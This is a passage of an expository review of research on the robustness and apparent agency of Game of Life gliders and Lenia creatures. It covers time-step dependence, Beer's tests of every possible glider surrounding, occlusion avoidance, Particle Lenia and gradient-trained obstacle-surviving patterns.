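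Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, mapped Lenia's parameter space more systematically. For each of eight kernels, they varied m and s to produce about 10,000 rules, with dt fixed at 0.1. They ran each rule on patches of random noise shaped like irregular polygons, with 64 patches at each of a range of sizes, for about 7,000 steps per patch. They sorted the runs by outcome. Some runs entered a loop, typically because all activity had died. In others, the activity typically spread over the whole grid and its centre of mass settled. The remaining runs corresponded strongly to moving gliders.

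Gliders tended to appear under rules where small patches of noise died out and large ones filled the grid, and they formed from patches near the size that separated the two outcomes. So a glider seems to need about the right amount of starting material, which fits the picture of a pattern balanced between dying out and growing without limit. All eight kernels gave similar maps, so this is probably not specific to one ring shape. The search also unexpectedly found new families of gliders beyond the edges of Chan's chart. However, the method detects only whether a glider forms from noise, and one that forms easily may still be easy to destroy.

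### Collisions as logic

Glider collisions make it possible to build computers in Life. A stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other, so where two streams cross, a glider from the first gets through only if the second has a gap. This computes "A and not B". With a gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, it is possible to build the other logic gates and combine them into circuits.

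Two Orbium can also annihilate each other, but Chan thought the same gate might be difficult to build in Lenia, because its movements and collisions are imprecise and the original rule had no known patterns that emit others. His extended rules do have emitters, but these are usually irregular and are usually moving patterns that leave stationary ones behind, so in 2020 he was still looking for a gun.

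The imprecision seems the harder problem. A Life glider always occupies whole-numbered positions and one of four shapes, so a collision can be repeated exactly. An Orbium can have any heading and can sit between grid positions. If one collision leaves it slightly off course, the rule doesn't correct the error, and it carries into the next collision. A circuit would also have to avoid every collision that ends in unlimited growth, since a single one would overrun it.

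This matters for Flint's control question because an AI-like machine would have to both compute and withstand its surroundings. Life has computers, but they are fragile. Chan's work on Lenia includes gliders that heal, but no computers built from them.

### Gliders that depend on the time step

Lenia's update has the form of Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a differential equation. The method repeatedly calculates the current rate of change and moves forward a small time step, dt, at that rate. Smaller steps normally bring the simulation closer to the true solution, so Chan expected Lenia to approach an ideal continuous system as dt shrank. When he cut dt for Orbium from 1/4 to 1/2560, its mass, speed and other measurements levelled off, as if towards a "true Orbium".

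Other gliders do not behave this way. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, studied a small glider called *Scutium gravidus*, which is stable when dt is between about 0.245 and 0.978 and vanishes at larger or smaller steps. A wider glider under the same rule does best near dt = 0.1. In a related automaton, a pattern hopped at dt = 0.1, meandered at 0.025 and followed a corkscrew path at 0.0125.

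Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, extended the tests to several automata and a simulated chemical system, varying the time step, the kernel radius in cells and the precision of the arithmetic. He calls a glider "non-Platonic" if it dies at one setting but lasts at a coarser one, because it then cannot be approximating an ideal form. Of five Lenia gliders, Orbium and one other behaved as ideal forms should, and three were non-Platonic. About half of all the gliders he tested were non-Platonic. At one setting, *Scutium gravidus* lasted 1,024 steps with 16-bit numbers but not with the more precise 32-bit or 64-bit ones.

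The cause is uncertain. Davis suggests that a coarse simulation may in effect run different equations, which happen to suit the glider. He gives the example of the Lorenz system, a standard model in chaos theory. With certain parameters, it settles to a fixed point when the step is 0.015 but becomes chaotic when the step is 0.03.

Even Orbium's case is disputed. Kojima and Ikegami (2023), in *Implementation of Lenia as a Reaction-Diffusion System*, found that it disappeared at dt = 0.5, as expected, but also at dt = 0.002. This is compatible with Davis's result, since he rarely tested steps below 0.01, but harder to reconcile with Chan's, since he tested steps even smaller than 0.002. Kojima and Ikegami may have used different parameters from Chan. Chan could also have missed a slow decay, because he averaged each measurement over 300 steps, which covers only about 0.12 units of time at his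 smallest step. This would be less likely if he had already run the pattern for much longer.

Kojima and Ikegami suspected that clipping made Orbium collapse at small time steps, and their tests gave mixed results. At dt = 0.002, Orbium persisted without the upper limit of 1, so clipping at the top had destroyed it there. At dt = 0.1, however, Orbium collapsed without the limit. It also failed to persist when they ran it at dt = 0.002 and clipped only every 0.1 units of time. The Orbium that people usually see, at dt = 0.1, therefore seems to depend on time steps and clipping together.

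Calcaterra and Boldt proved that, as the time step shrinks, a Lenia simulation converges to a single well-defined flow in continuous time. They needed an unusual method because clipping makes the rate of change jump. In empty space, a cell at exactly 0 stays there, but the value of a cell even slightly above 0 falls at full speed. The theorem does not establish which patterns exist in the continuous system, but a glider that vanishes at every sufficiently small step probably has no counterpart there and survives at larger steps only because they are coarse.

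### Asymptotic Lenia

In 2021, Kawaguchi and colleagues proposed a version of the rule that does not need clipping. In Asymptotic Lenia, the potential sets a target between 0 and 1, and each cell moves a fraction dt of the way towards it:

```
T(u) = (G(u) + 1) / 2
A(t + dt) = A(t) + dt · ( T(U) − A(t) )
```

With the values used above, a potential of 0.165 gives a target of 0.61. A cell at 0.50 then moves to 0.511, and would approach 0.61 ever more slowly if its potential stayed the same. Since the state can never pass its target, it stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, and the rule becomes an ordinary differential equation in time. Kojima and Ikegami ran a glider in this system and found that it persisted at dt = 0.002, though not at 0.5. In *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia*, Kojima, Yevenko and Ikegami (2025) used the differential equation to derive a condition that self-propelling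 patterns satisfy, and combined this with gradient-based optimisation to discover a variety of gliders.

The new rule does not make every glider independent of the time step. In *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, Davis (2024) reports a glider that persists for 100 steps at dt = 0.20 but is lost at 0.17 and 0.26. He also charted the combinations of time step and kernel radius at which it survives, and the border of that region was ragged at every magnification he tried. His runs for this chart lasted at most 10 units of time, so some settings he counts as stable might fail in longer runs, but the failures already seen at finer settings would remain.

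### Is a step-dependent glider robust?

One defence of such gliders is that the time step is part of the rule. Life has a step of 1, and we don't consider its glider flawed for having no continuous version. Nor do we expect a bacterium to survive a change in the laws of physics. In research on agency, the question is whether a pattern withstands disturbances to itself and its surroundings while the rule stays fixed. *Scutium gravidus* at dt = 0.3 could in principle withstand such disturbances very well.

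I think this defence is right, but it does not cover all the cases. The wide glider that Davis and Bongard studied can last for thousands of steps at dt = 0.1 and then become unstable, depending on the size of the grid, where on the grid it starts and how the computer rounds numbers. Changing the starting position or the rounding amounts to a tiny disturbance to the state. If such disturbances can decide whether a pattern survives, the pattern isn't robust even with its rule held fixed.

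It is also unclear how much of a glider's persistence the rule explains. *Scutium gravidus* tolerates a fourfold range of step sizes, so its survival does not depend on one finely chosen value. Davis's Asymptotic Lenia glider has a much narrower range, and its persistence probably depends more on the chosen step size. We cannot treat either glider as a sample of what smooth physical laws would produce, although the prospect of such samples was part of Lenia's appeal as an alternative to Life.

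Researchers can check a behavioural result by repeating the test with a smaller time step and a finer grid. Davis and Bongard recommend considering step size when optimising patterns to avoid obstacles, because it can change how a pattern moves as well as whether it survives. If a creature still turns away from an obstacle at half the step size, the turn is less likely to be an artefact of the simulation. If it doesn't, the turn is still real behaviour in the original automaton, but it is weak evidence about other automata.

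## Tests that disturb untrained patterns: the Life glider and Lenia creatures

To test directly how robust a pattern is, researchers hold the rule and time step fixed, disturb the pattern in many ways and record what happens. They have done this for the Life glider and several Lenia creatures. Nobody trained these patterns to cope with disturbances, so any robustness they have comes from the rule and their own form.

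### Every possible surrounding of a glider

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) gives a concrete example of a cognitive domain, the set of disturbances that a system survives. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, counts the dead cells next to a glider's live cells as part of the glider, because it moves correctly only if they are dead. This gives 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. Another 24 cells surround them, and each can be live or dead, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried every one in an otherwise empty grid and checked whether there was still a glider one step later.

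The answer depends on the glider's shape at the time. A glider alternates between a "wedge", which has three live cells in a row, and a "rocket", which does not.

| Outcome after one step | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Keeps its heading but stays a wedge | 21,112 | 0 |
| Reverses its heading | 43,008 | 0 |
| Turns by 90 degrees | 0 | 7,040 |
| All survivors | 72,440 | 22,496 |
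| Share of surroundings that destroy it | 99.57% | 99.87% |

It is possible to follow one of the reversals by hand. Here the glider's live cells are # and the extra live cells around it are o:

```
before            one step later
o . # . . o       . . . . . .
. . . # . .       . . . # . .
. # # # . o       . . # # . .
. . . . . o       . . # . # .
```

The wedge on the left was travelling down and to the right. The pattern on the right is a complete glider travelling up and to the left, and the four extra cells have all died. Four of the glider's five live cells are where they would have been without the disturbance. The extra cells turned the glider around just by preventing a birth at the left of the second row and causing one at the right of the bottom row.

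Beer found that a glider can turn, or otherwise change without breaking up, only when there are at least two separate groups of live cells around it. Two gliders that meet in an otherwise empty grid therefore never turn each other. Either both continue unchanged or at least one breaks up.

The shares in the table give every surrounding equal weight, so on average half of the 24 cells are live, which makes the test severe. If only one of the 24 cells is live, Life's rule implies that a wedge survives in 13 of the 24 positions and a rocket in 14. In those cases the extra cell dies at once and has no further effect. The glider's survival rate is thus over half or under one per cent, depending on how we choose the disturbances.

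When Beer let the surroundings evolve by Life's rule, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 one-step survivors lasted a second step, and 2,241 lasted more than ten. Others broke up because the debris around them changed and hit them again. In one of the larger surroundings Beer sampled, debris knocked a glider off its normal cycle four times, reversing its heading once, before the glider broke up. Gliders that survived often left a block behind. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) analyses the glider and its environment together. In sufficiently small grids, Beer could work out every possible life of a glider, meaning every sequence of states that the glider and its surroundings allow each other.

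In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul treat a glider as dead if anything disrupts its organisation to any degree. They acknowledge that the result would change if they let the glider re-form. By their standard, a block that loses a corner and regrows it has died, and the regrown block is a new one.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the theorists behind the enactive criteria for agency, argues that self-production alone gives a system only a norm of survival or destruction. To have better and worse states, the system must also regulate itself with respect to the limits of what it can survive. Beer replies that a glider's state already affects its prospects, since it survives about three times as many surroundings in its wedge form as in its rocket form. But a glider switches between these forms on a fixed schedule,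 and nothing in it delays the switch when danger is near. It also cannot respond to danger before contact. Beer and colleagues note that cells beyond its immediate surroundings help determine whether it will survive but do not affect it yet.

### Hiding part of a Lenia creature's surroundings

Lenia's wide kernels allow an earlier response. To study it, Cool and colleagues left the creature's surroundings empty and hid parts of them. They marked regions of the grid as occluded, meaning that cells there contribute nothing to the potential of any cell, the weighted average that determines whether it grows. Simply leaving these cells out of the sum would have been the same as declaring them empty, so the researchers renormalised the kernel:

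```
U = [ K * (A · (1 − B)) ] / [ K * (1 − B) ]
```

B is 1 at occluded cells and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is the weighted sum of the visible cells, and the denominator is the share of the kernel's weight that falls on them. Suppose an occlusion hides 30 per cent of a cell's kernel by weight and the weighted sum is 0.105. The potential is then 0.105 / 0.7 = 0.15. The cell grows or decays as if the hidden part of its neighbourhood had the same weighted average as the visible part.

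That is often a poor guess. A cell at a creature's front has the body behind it and empty space ahead. If an occlusion hides 20 per cent of its kernel, all of it empty, the potential rises by a quarter. With the Orbium settings used earlier (m = 0.15, s = 0.015), this has opposite effects on different cells:

| Potential without occlusion | Growth | Potential with occlusion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
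| 0.150 | +1.00 | 0.188 | −0.91 |
| 0.120 | −0.73 | 0.150 | +1.00 |

So a patch with no matter in it can stop growth in one part of the creature and start it in another. One cannot tell from the formula whether this will turn the creature towards the patch or away from it.

Cool and colleagues took four moving creatures from Chan's catalogue, each with its own rule, and enlarged them to cover more cells. This makes it less likely that a coarse grid explains the results, but it does not address effects of the time step. They built ten environments whose occluded regions differed in size, spacing, curvature and slope. They ran each creature for 2,000 steps from the centre of each environment in each of 360 starting directions, for a total of 3,600 runs per creature.

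To decide whether a creature was still itself, the researchers compared lists of its cell values sorted by size. They measured the distance between two lists as the average gap between entries at the same rank (the Wasserstein-1 distance). For each creature, they recorded 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed runs at 90 headings and took the median list as its typical form. The largest distance between any snapshot and the typical form set the limit of normal variation. A creature that came back within this limit counted as recovered, and one whose total mass fell below 0.01 counted as dead. The remaining cases were explosions, in which activity grows without bound, and metamorphoses, in which the creature becomes a different pattern.

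### Which creatures turned away, and how

Orbium, which the study labels O2u, survived longest on average. It travels straight until the kernels of its live cells begin to overlap an occluded region. If the region is on its right, Orbium rotates left, more strongly as it gets closer. The turn begins before its body reaches the region. Orbium turns best when it approaches at an angle. A head-on approach disturbs both flanks about equally, which presumably leaves little to push it to one side.

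The other two creatures that turned, K4s and K6s, did so differently. K4s often travelled along the edge of an occluded region and shot off in a new direction at the end. When it met one head-on, it sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape and then moved off in the opposite direction. K6s also followed the edges and could survive for a long time with much of its kernel area hidden. The fourth creature, S1s, usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues call the tendency to turn away "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, in contrast to infotaxis, movement towards places with more information.

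To find out why the creatures differed, the researchers mapped where each one was sensitive. They placed a permanent 3×3-cell occlusion on one live cell of a creature, ran the simulation, and repeated this for every live cell. For each position, they recorded how long recovery took, how far the creature strayed from its typical form, and how much its heading changed.

In all four creatures, a patch on the right flank tended to cause a turn to the left, and a patch on the left a turn to the right. The dangerous places varied:

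- O2u died if the patch was at the middle of its leading edge or in parts of its core. The areas ahead of these caused turns, some of nearly 180 degrees.
- K4s had a few lethal spots behind areas that caused strong turns. Its core and rear recovered quickly.
- K6s never died, but patches along its axis of symmetry sometimes made it explode or turn into something else. Its turns were small.
- S1s died from patches along most of its front, so an obstacle ahead would rarely disturb only the parts that make it turn.

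The creatures' motion may explain some of the difference between front and rear. The occlusion stays fixed on the grid, so a moving creature should soon leave behind a patch under its rear, but its body has to pass over a patch under its front.

### Why large turns need long recoveries

The creature's heading changed greatly only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted on the way, and barely changed when it recovered quickly with little distortion. This link does not come from the way distance was measured, because the measure ignores orientation and so does not count a turn as distortion.

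A disturbed creature can be compared to a marble pushed in a gutter that has been bent into a closed ring. The marble's height in the gutter corresponds to the creature's shape, and its position around the ring to the creature's heading. After a push, gravity brings the marble back to the bottom of the gutter but not to the same place around the ring. If the push sends it high up the side, it may come down far from where it started, and if it goes over the rim, it does not return.

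Cool and colleagues explain the creatures' turns by how close a disturbance brings them to the edge of their basin of attraction. The areas where a disturbance causes large turns lie next to areas where it is lethal, which suggests that disturbing them takes the creature close to that edge. Near the edge, small differences in the disturbance lead to very different recoveries, so the creature's heading can change a lot. Disturbances that leave the creature deep inside the basin turn it only slightly, though many slight turns can add up.

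The marble analogy differs from the results in one respect. A push along the gutter would move the marble far around the ring without lifting it, which is equivalent to a creature turning quickly without distortion. Such a change is possible, since Chan could rotate an Orbium by hand without disturbing its form, but the researchers never saw an occlusion cause one. Many long, distorted recoveries ended with the heading nearly unchanged.

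The ability to turn comes with a risk. K6s was the hardest to kill with small patches but turned weakly, while O2u turned sharply but had a lethal core. The arrangement of the sensitive areas seems to matter. In O2u, the areas that cause turns are in front of the lethal ones, so an obstacle ahead reaches the turning areas first.

### Partial equifinality

The creatures in this study show equifinality, the convergence of different starting states on one end state, for shape but not for heading. Cool and colleagues call this "partial equifinality". An Orbium that survives a disturbance regains its form regardless of the details, but the details determine which way it ends up facing.

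The researchers argue that navigation is possible because recovery does not restore the creature's old heading. If it did, the creature would resume its course and run into the same occlusion again. They call heading a free variable, since nothing in Lenia's rule favours one direction over another. A creature can navigate only if it has such a variable and disturbances change it. S1s meets the first condition but barely meets the second, since most frontal disturbances kill it before it can turn.

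They suggest that this may generalise, and that a system with many free variables could respond to a disturbance by shifting along them instead of undoing it completely. The four creatures do not test this conjecture, because they differ in how well disturbances change their heading, not in how many free variables they have.

Partial equifinality is also quite easy to achieve. The marble in the ring-shaped gutter has it, because it returns to its original height but not its original position. The Life glider has it too. Of the surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, 59 per cent reverse its heading and leave an intact glider. We therefore cannot tell whether a system is an agent by checking for partial equifinality. The more demanding claim is that the free variable changes in a direction that helps the pattern survive.

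### Avoidance as a side effect of repair

Cool and colleagues attribute the turns to the same dynamics that maintain the creature's form, which in effect makes avoidance a by-product of repair. They do not claim that the creatures represent danger. They say that turning away from an occlusion, rather than towards it, is a fixed property of each creature that could have been otherwise.

A by-product can still be useful. If an animal's repair process happened to turn it away from danger, natural selection could preserve the process for that reason, and biologists would readily call the result avoidance. No such selection has taken place in Lenia, which leaves the question of whether the turns help the creatures.

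There is good evidence that the turns depend on the creature's state, and they are more structured than a ball's bounce off a wall. The same 3×3 patch causes a left turn, a right turn, no turn or death depending on where it falls, and the response differs between creatures in ways that match their maps.

The evidence that turning prolongs survival is weaker. Orbium turns well and lives longest, and S1s hardly turns and dies first, but these creatures also differ in size, rule and toughness. K6s seems to survive largely by tolerating occlusion. Four creatures are too few to separate the benefit of turning from the benefit of toughness. There is also a selection effect, because a change of heading was measurable only in creatures that recovered. Any that turned towards an occlusion and died would be missing from the data.

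An experiment could test whether the direction in which an Orbium turns after a disturbance helps it survive. After an Orbium has recovered and turned, say, 40 degrees to the left, the experimenter could rotate it to face 40 degrees to the right of its old course. If the direction of the turn matters, the rotated creatures should die sooner than those left alone. If they survive equally long, the turn is a side effect with no particular benefit. The experiment would be easy to carry out because rotation does not harm an Orbium.

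Cool and colleagues also note that they studied only four creatures, one kind of disturbance at one scale, and ten environments. They do not know why some rules link disturbances to changes of heading and others don't, and they cannot predict from a rule whether its creatures will turn away. Their result of three out of four is therefore not an estimate of how common the behaviour is in Lenia.

They also use the results to challenge Heylighen's requirement that a goal be a far-from-equilibrium attractor, because it excludes Lenia, which has no energy variable. They would prefer to grade goal-directedness by the shape of a system's attractors and basins, which puts a ball in a bowl and a Lenia creature on the same scale. This would let researchers compare systems without arguing about thermodynamics, but it would mean dropping the idea that the creature has something the ball lacks. So far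 there is no formula for the scale.

### Stretching a cloud of particles

Particle Lenia is a version of Lenia without a grid, in which matter consists of particles that move freely. Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Randazzo, in *Particle Lenia*, provide an online demonstration in which visitors can add particles, herd them and save the creatures they form. Each particle moves in whatever direction most steeply lowers the energy at its own position:

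```
dp/dt = −∇E(p),   E = R − G(U)
```

p is the particle's position, and R is a repulsion between particles less than one unit apart. U is the Lenia potential, which adds up contributions from the other particles. Each contribution depends on distance and, in the study described below, peaks at a distance of 4. G is a bell-shaped growth curve, as in Lenia, so a particle tends to move to where the surrounding density is close to the value at which G peaks. This can raise the energy of its neighbours, so the total energy doesn't have to fall steadily, and some arrangements keep rotating.

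Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, tested how such arrangements respond to a sudden stretch. They scattered 200 particles at random over a square, let them settle for 4,000 steps, doubled every particle's horizontal coordinate and ran the simulation until step 10,000. They did this 100 times with different random starts.

With the first growth settings tested, the particles settled before the stretch into one of three kinds of arrangement, with average energies near 0, −0.2 and −0.3. After the stretch, instead of recovering their earlier arrangements, the particles in all 100 runs converged on nearly the same energy and on a single rotating arrangement, called a "rotor". The disturbance seems to have knocked them out of shallower energy basins and let them fall into a deeper one. This is a kind of equifinality, but nearly the opposite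 of the Orbium's, which returns to its own form.

The researchers then varied the centre and width of the growth curve. Before the stretch they found 11 kinds of stable arrangement, with names such as "sunflower", "sea urchin" and "three clouds". To compare responses to the stretch, they defined two measures from the total energy during the last 2,000 steps. Diversity is how much the average energy varies between the 100 runs, and time instability is how much the energy fluctuates within a run. They treated both as signs of adaptivity, the capacity to adjust to remain viable, because a system with many stable arrangements and several routes between them has more ways to respond.

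Where both measures were high, Horibe and colleagues usually found a "worm". A few low-energy particles wander irregularly and draw in the high-energy ones around them, until almost all the particles form a spiky, constantly changing body. When the growth curve was centred on 0.6 with a width of 0.09, the final energies of different runs ranged from −0.2 to 0.4. The researchers regard the worm as adaptive because it keeps its structure while remaining unstable over time.

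This reading seems generous. Particles cannot vanish, so the simulation has no equivalent of death, and without one it is hard to say what the worm is staying viable against. A system scores higher on both measures if it has not settled, so a cloud of particles still slowly relaxing towards an ordinary stable arrangement would also score highly. The runs ended only 60 units of time after the stretch, and running them ten times as long would help to show whether worms last. Horibe and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is yet properly defined, and that measuring agency directly would require other methods.

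### Comparing Life with Lenia

Beer found 99.57 per cent of surroundings lethal to the glider, while the Orbium survived for a long time, but the tests are too different to show that Lenia creatures are far more robust. Beer changed the glider's surroundings and left its own 22 cells intact. Cool and colleagues hid cells without adding any matter, and Horibe and colleagues moved the whole body. None of these studies surrounded an Orbium with random matter, which would be the closest counterpart to Beer's test.

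The standards of survival also differ, in a way that favours Lenia. Cool and colleagues can count K4s as recovered when it collapses into a pulsating shape and emerges travelling the other way, whereas Beer would count it as dead and replaced. He rejected the techniques that Life enthusiasts have developed for turning gliders around because, in every case he had examined, they destroy the glider and create another several steps later. Under a standard that allows such gaps, some of these cases would be recoveries, and the glider would look considerably more robust than his figures suggest.

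Neither method transfers easily to the other system. Every live cell in Life has the value 1, so sorting a glider's live cells by value gives a list of five ones, which any five live cells on the grid would match. Beer and colleagues derive the limits of a glider's viability from a network of separate processes, one for each cell. In a continuous automaton the processes form a continuum, and they say it is not clear what would replace the network. They suggest approaching Lenia gradually, through automata with increasingly large neighbourhoods.

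However we count survivors, Lenia creatures have room for a graded response to disturbance that the Life glider lacks. Life's cells are affected only by their immediate neighbours, so a glider stays undisturbed until it touches something, and then a single step determines whether it carries on, turns or breaks up. A Lenia creature's cells respond across the width of the kernel, so the disturbance builds up over many steps and the creature can turn gradually before its body makes contact.

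Neither system does perfectly on a gentler and more comparable test. Life enthusiasts have posed the open problem of whether any Life pattern can recover from every possible change to a single cell. The closest equivalent for Lenia is the set of 3×3 maps, in which none of the four creatures recovered from every patch. No patch killed K6s, but some made it explode or become a different pattern.

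## Lenia patterns optimised to survive obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, selected patterns for survival, which had not been done with these untrained creatures. They used gradient descent to adjust a Lenia rule and a starting pattern together until the pattern could cross a field of obstacles and keep its form. Their revised version, published in *Science Advances* under the same title (2025), has the same counts but stricter wording. They call any stable pattern an "agent" in the preprint, but in the published version they reserve "sensorimotor agent" for a pattern that forms a stable body, moves, and survives at least 95 per cent of the runs in an obstacle test.

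### Obstacles that act by touch

The grid has 256 by 256 cells and two layers, or channels. One layer holds the obstacles, which are disks with a radius of 10 cells, and the other holds the matter that can form patterns. The researchers wrote a rule by hand that gives the matter layer a growth rate of about −10 inside an obstacle, enough to empty a full cell in a single step.

This rule's kernel reaches only four cells, and no other kernel takes input from the obstacle layer. A pattern can therefore respond to an obstacle only through the damage the obstacle causes, which the researchers compare to touch rather than sight. Orbium often steered away from the occlusions used by Cool and colleagues but often dies when it hits one of these obstacles, possibly because the obstacles destroy matter, whereas the occlusions hid it.

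The matter layer follows ten kernels at once, each with its own growth curve, and the program adds up their effects. Chan's original kernels had a fixed number of rings, which gradient descent cannot change. Hamon and colleagues built each kernel from three bell-shaped bumps with adjustable heights, widths and positions, so that a bump can shrink to nothing. This gives 132 parameters:

```
each kernel:  3 bumps × (height, width, position)        9
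              size, growth centre, growth width, strength 4
ten kernels:  10 × 13                                   130
shared:       maximum radius R, and T, where dt = 1/T     2
total                                                   132
```

R and T start at random values, and gradient descent does not change them. It adjusts the other 130 parameters and the 1,600 cell values of a 40-by-40 starting patch.

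### A loss that measures distance travelled

During training, the program runs the rule for 50 steps and compares the final grid with a picture of a disk at a target position:

```
loss = average over all cells of (A₅₀ − D)²

D = 0.9     within 5 cells of the target
D = 0.135   from 5 to 10 cells away
D = 0       everywhere else
```

A₅₀ is the matter layer after 50 steps. Backpropagation works backwards through those steps to find how each parameter and each starting cell affects the loss, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce it. A low loss requires a compact pattern in the right place, so the loss penalises patterns that die out or spread over the grid.

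This works only if the pattern already comes close to the target. Expanding the square shows why:

```
Σ(A − D)² = ΣA² + ΣD² − 2 ΣA·D
```

If the pattern and the disk do not overlap, the last term is zero. Moving the pattern a little closer then does not change the loss, and the only way to lower it is to shrink the pattern. Training on a distant target from the start would therefore push the pattern towards extinction.

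Clipping also makes training harder, because a small change earlier in the run usually doesn't affect the value of a cell that the program has clipped to 0 or 1, so the gradient there vanishes. This is one reason the researchers limited training runs to 50 steps.

### Ever farther targets

The solution is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. Hamon and colleagues took it from a kind of diversity search that researchers first developed to model curiosity in children. Such a search tries to collect solutions to many different tasks instead of perfecting one. It begins with 40 random parameter sets, records where each pattern ends up, and then repeats these steps 120 times:

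1. It draws a target position, usually a little beyond the places that earlier patterns have reached.
2. It takes from its records the parameter set whose pattern came nearest to the target, passing over those whose patterns had nearly vanished or exploded.
3. It improves that set by gradient descent, with eight obstacles in new random places at every step. In four rounds out of five it first mutates the parameters at random and then takes 15 gradient steps. In the remaining round it takes 125 steps without mutation.
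4. It tests the result on 20 new obstacle layouts and records the average position reached.

Early targets lie in the left half of the grid, which has no obstacles, so a pattern only has to hold together and move to reach them. Every simulation lasts 50 steps, so farther targets require faster patterns, and the farthest lie among the obstacles on the right. One search that the researchers charted reached the farthest position indirectly, by building on solutions for other targets. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025) let a person narrow a similar search while it is running.

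Hamon and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they replaced gradient descent with random mutation, most patterns vanished or exploded. When they drew targets evenly from the whole grid, many targets were out of reach, and the ten runs produced 110 moving patterns instead of 486. Training without obstacles produced patterns that were faster on an empty grid but far less robust, especially to moving obstacles, even when compared at equal speed. The equal-speed comparison is the best evidence that training on obstacles itself makes patterns more robust.

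### More robust patterns, but not a larger share

Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 parameter sets. The researchers ran these for up to 2,000 steps, forty times as long as in training, on a grid without obstacles. A pattern counted as stable if it remained a single body, its mass neither vanished nor grew past about a tenth of the grid, and its average mass changed by no more than a factor of two between the first and last quarters of the run. It counted as moving if its centre travelled more than 100 cells from its starting point within 1,000 steps.

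Hamon and colleagues then tested each moving pattern on 50 layouts of 24 obstacles, each with one obstacle in the pattern's path. The pattern's robustness score is the share of these runs in which it still counted as stable at the end. For comparison, they also drew parameter sets at random until they had used the same number of Lenia runs.

| | Trained search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Lenia runs | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
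| Parameter sets produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns scoring at least 0.95 | 261 | 20 |
| Robust share of moving patterns | 54% | 67% |

The trained search found 13 times as many robust patterns as random search in the same number of runs. Each run needed more computation, because backpropagation adds a backward pass, but that would not cancel the gain. The robust share of its moving patterns was no higher, though, at 54 per cent compared with 67 per cent for random search. With only 30 random patterns, that gap could be chance.

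The trained share looks worse than it is for two reasons. The 1,600 sets include the random starting sets and those from early rounds, whose patterns never met an obstacle in training. Fast patterns also face a harder test because they probably hit far more obstacles. The ten best trained patterns averaged 1.94 cells per step and the ten best random ones 0.53, so in 2,000 steps a trained pattern would cover nearly 3,900 cells and a random one about 1,100.

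The total of 261 also makes the method look more reliable than it is. In the preprint's breakdown by run, two of the ten runs produced 183 of these patterns, while three others produced one or two each and one produced none. In the two best runs, 98 per cent of moving patterns were robust, against 26 per cent in the other eight. Parameter sets within a run descend from one another, so many of the 261 patterns are probably closely related. A safer claim is that nine of the ten runs found at least one robust pattern.

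The obstacle test measures only survival, so a pattern that stopped moving or settled into a different compact form would still pass. Cool and colleagues, by contrast, required a creature to return to its typical distribution of cell values. Hamon and colleagues also measured speed among obstacles, which detects patterns that get stuck, but a high robustness score does not by itself show that a pattern steers.

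### Conditions that training did not include

The researchers then tested the patterns under 45 other conditions. They took the ten best from the trained search, from random search and from Chan's catalogue, where "best" means fastest among obstacles with a robustness above 0.95. The figures are the average share of ten runs that each group survived, as Hamon and colleagues report them:

| Condition | Trained | Random | Chan's catalogue |
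|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Strongest noise in the starting patch | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Strongest noise at every update | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Kernel radius 0.15 times the original | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
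| Kernel radius 2.15 times the original | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The groups differ little in how well they survive stationary obstacles. Some patterns in Chan's catalogue already survived them, although Orbium does not do so reliably. Training improved survival most clearly against moving obstacles, which no pattern met during training. Part of that gain comes from comparing the ten best of 261 patterns in one group with the ten best of 20 in another. The wider group of 91 trained patterns with speeds above 1 survived less often, scoring 0.81 at an obstacle speed of 1 and 0.34 at a speed of 2.

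The trained patterns did worse than Chan's when the researchers added noise to every update, even though the noise stopped 100 steps before the end to give the patterns time to recover. One possible reason is that the program divides the noise by T, so patterns with long time steps receive more noise. A search for patterns that travel far in 50 steps may well favour long time steps. That would also explain some of the speed advantage, since the researchers measured speed in cells per step.

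Trained patterns kept their form when each cell updated only at random times, averaging between 0.2 and 1.8 updates per step. They also survived most changes of scale, which suggests that few depend on a particular grid resolution. The failure of Chan's patterns at the smallest scale is less informative, because their kernels often start with a radius of 13 cells and shrink to about two. Hamon and colleagues did not test the patterns at a smaller time step, which would be the most important check because Davis found gliders that vanish when the step shrinks.

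Even with the strongest noise added to the starting patch, a stable pattern formed in 94 per cent of runs. Cell values lie between 0 and 1, and this noise had a standard deviation of 4.5, so it must have obscured almost everything that gradient descent had put there. The researchers infer that the mature form is a strong attractor under the trained rule, which fits the objection that the goal lies in the rule. Simple disks of the right size with a gradient across them grew into the same form, and very large disks split into several creatures. Many smaller or symmetrical disks died.

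### Damage and collisions

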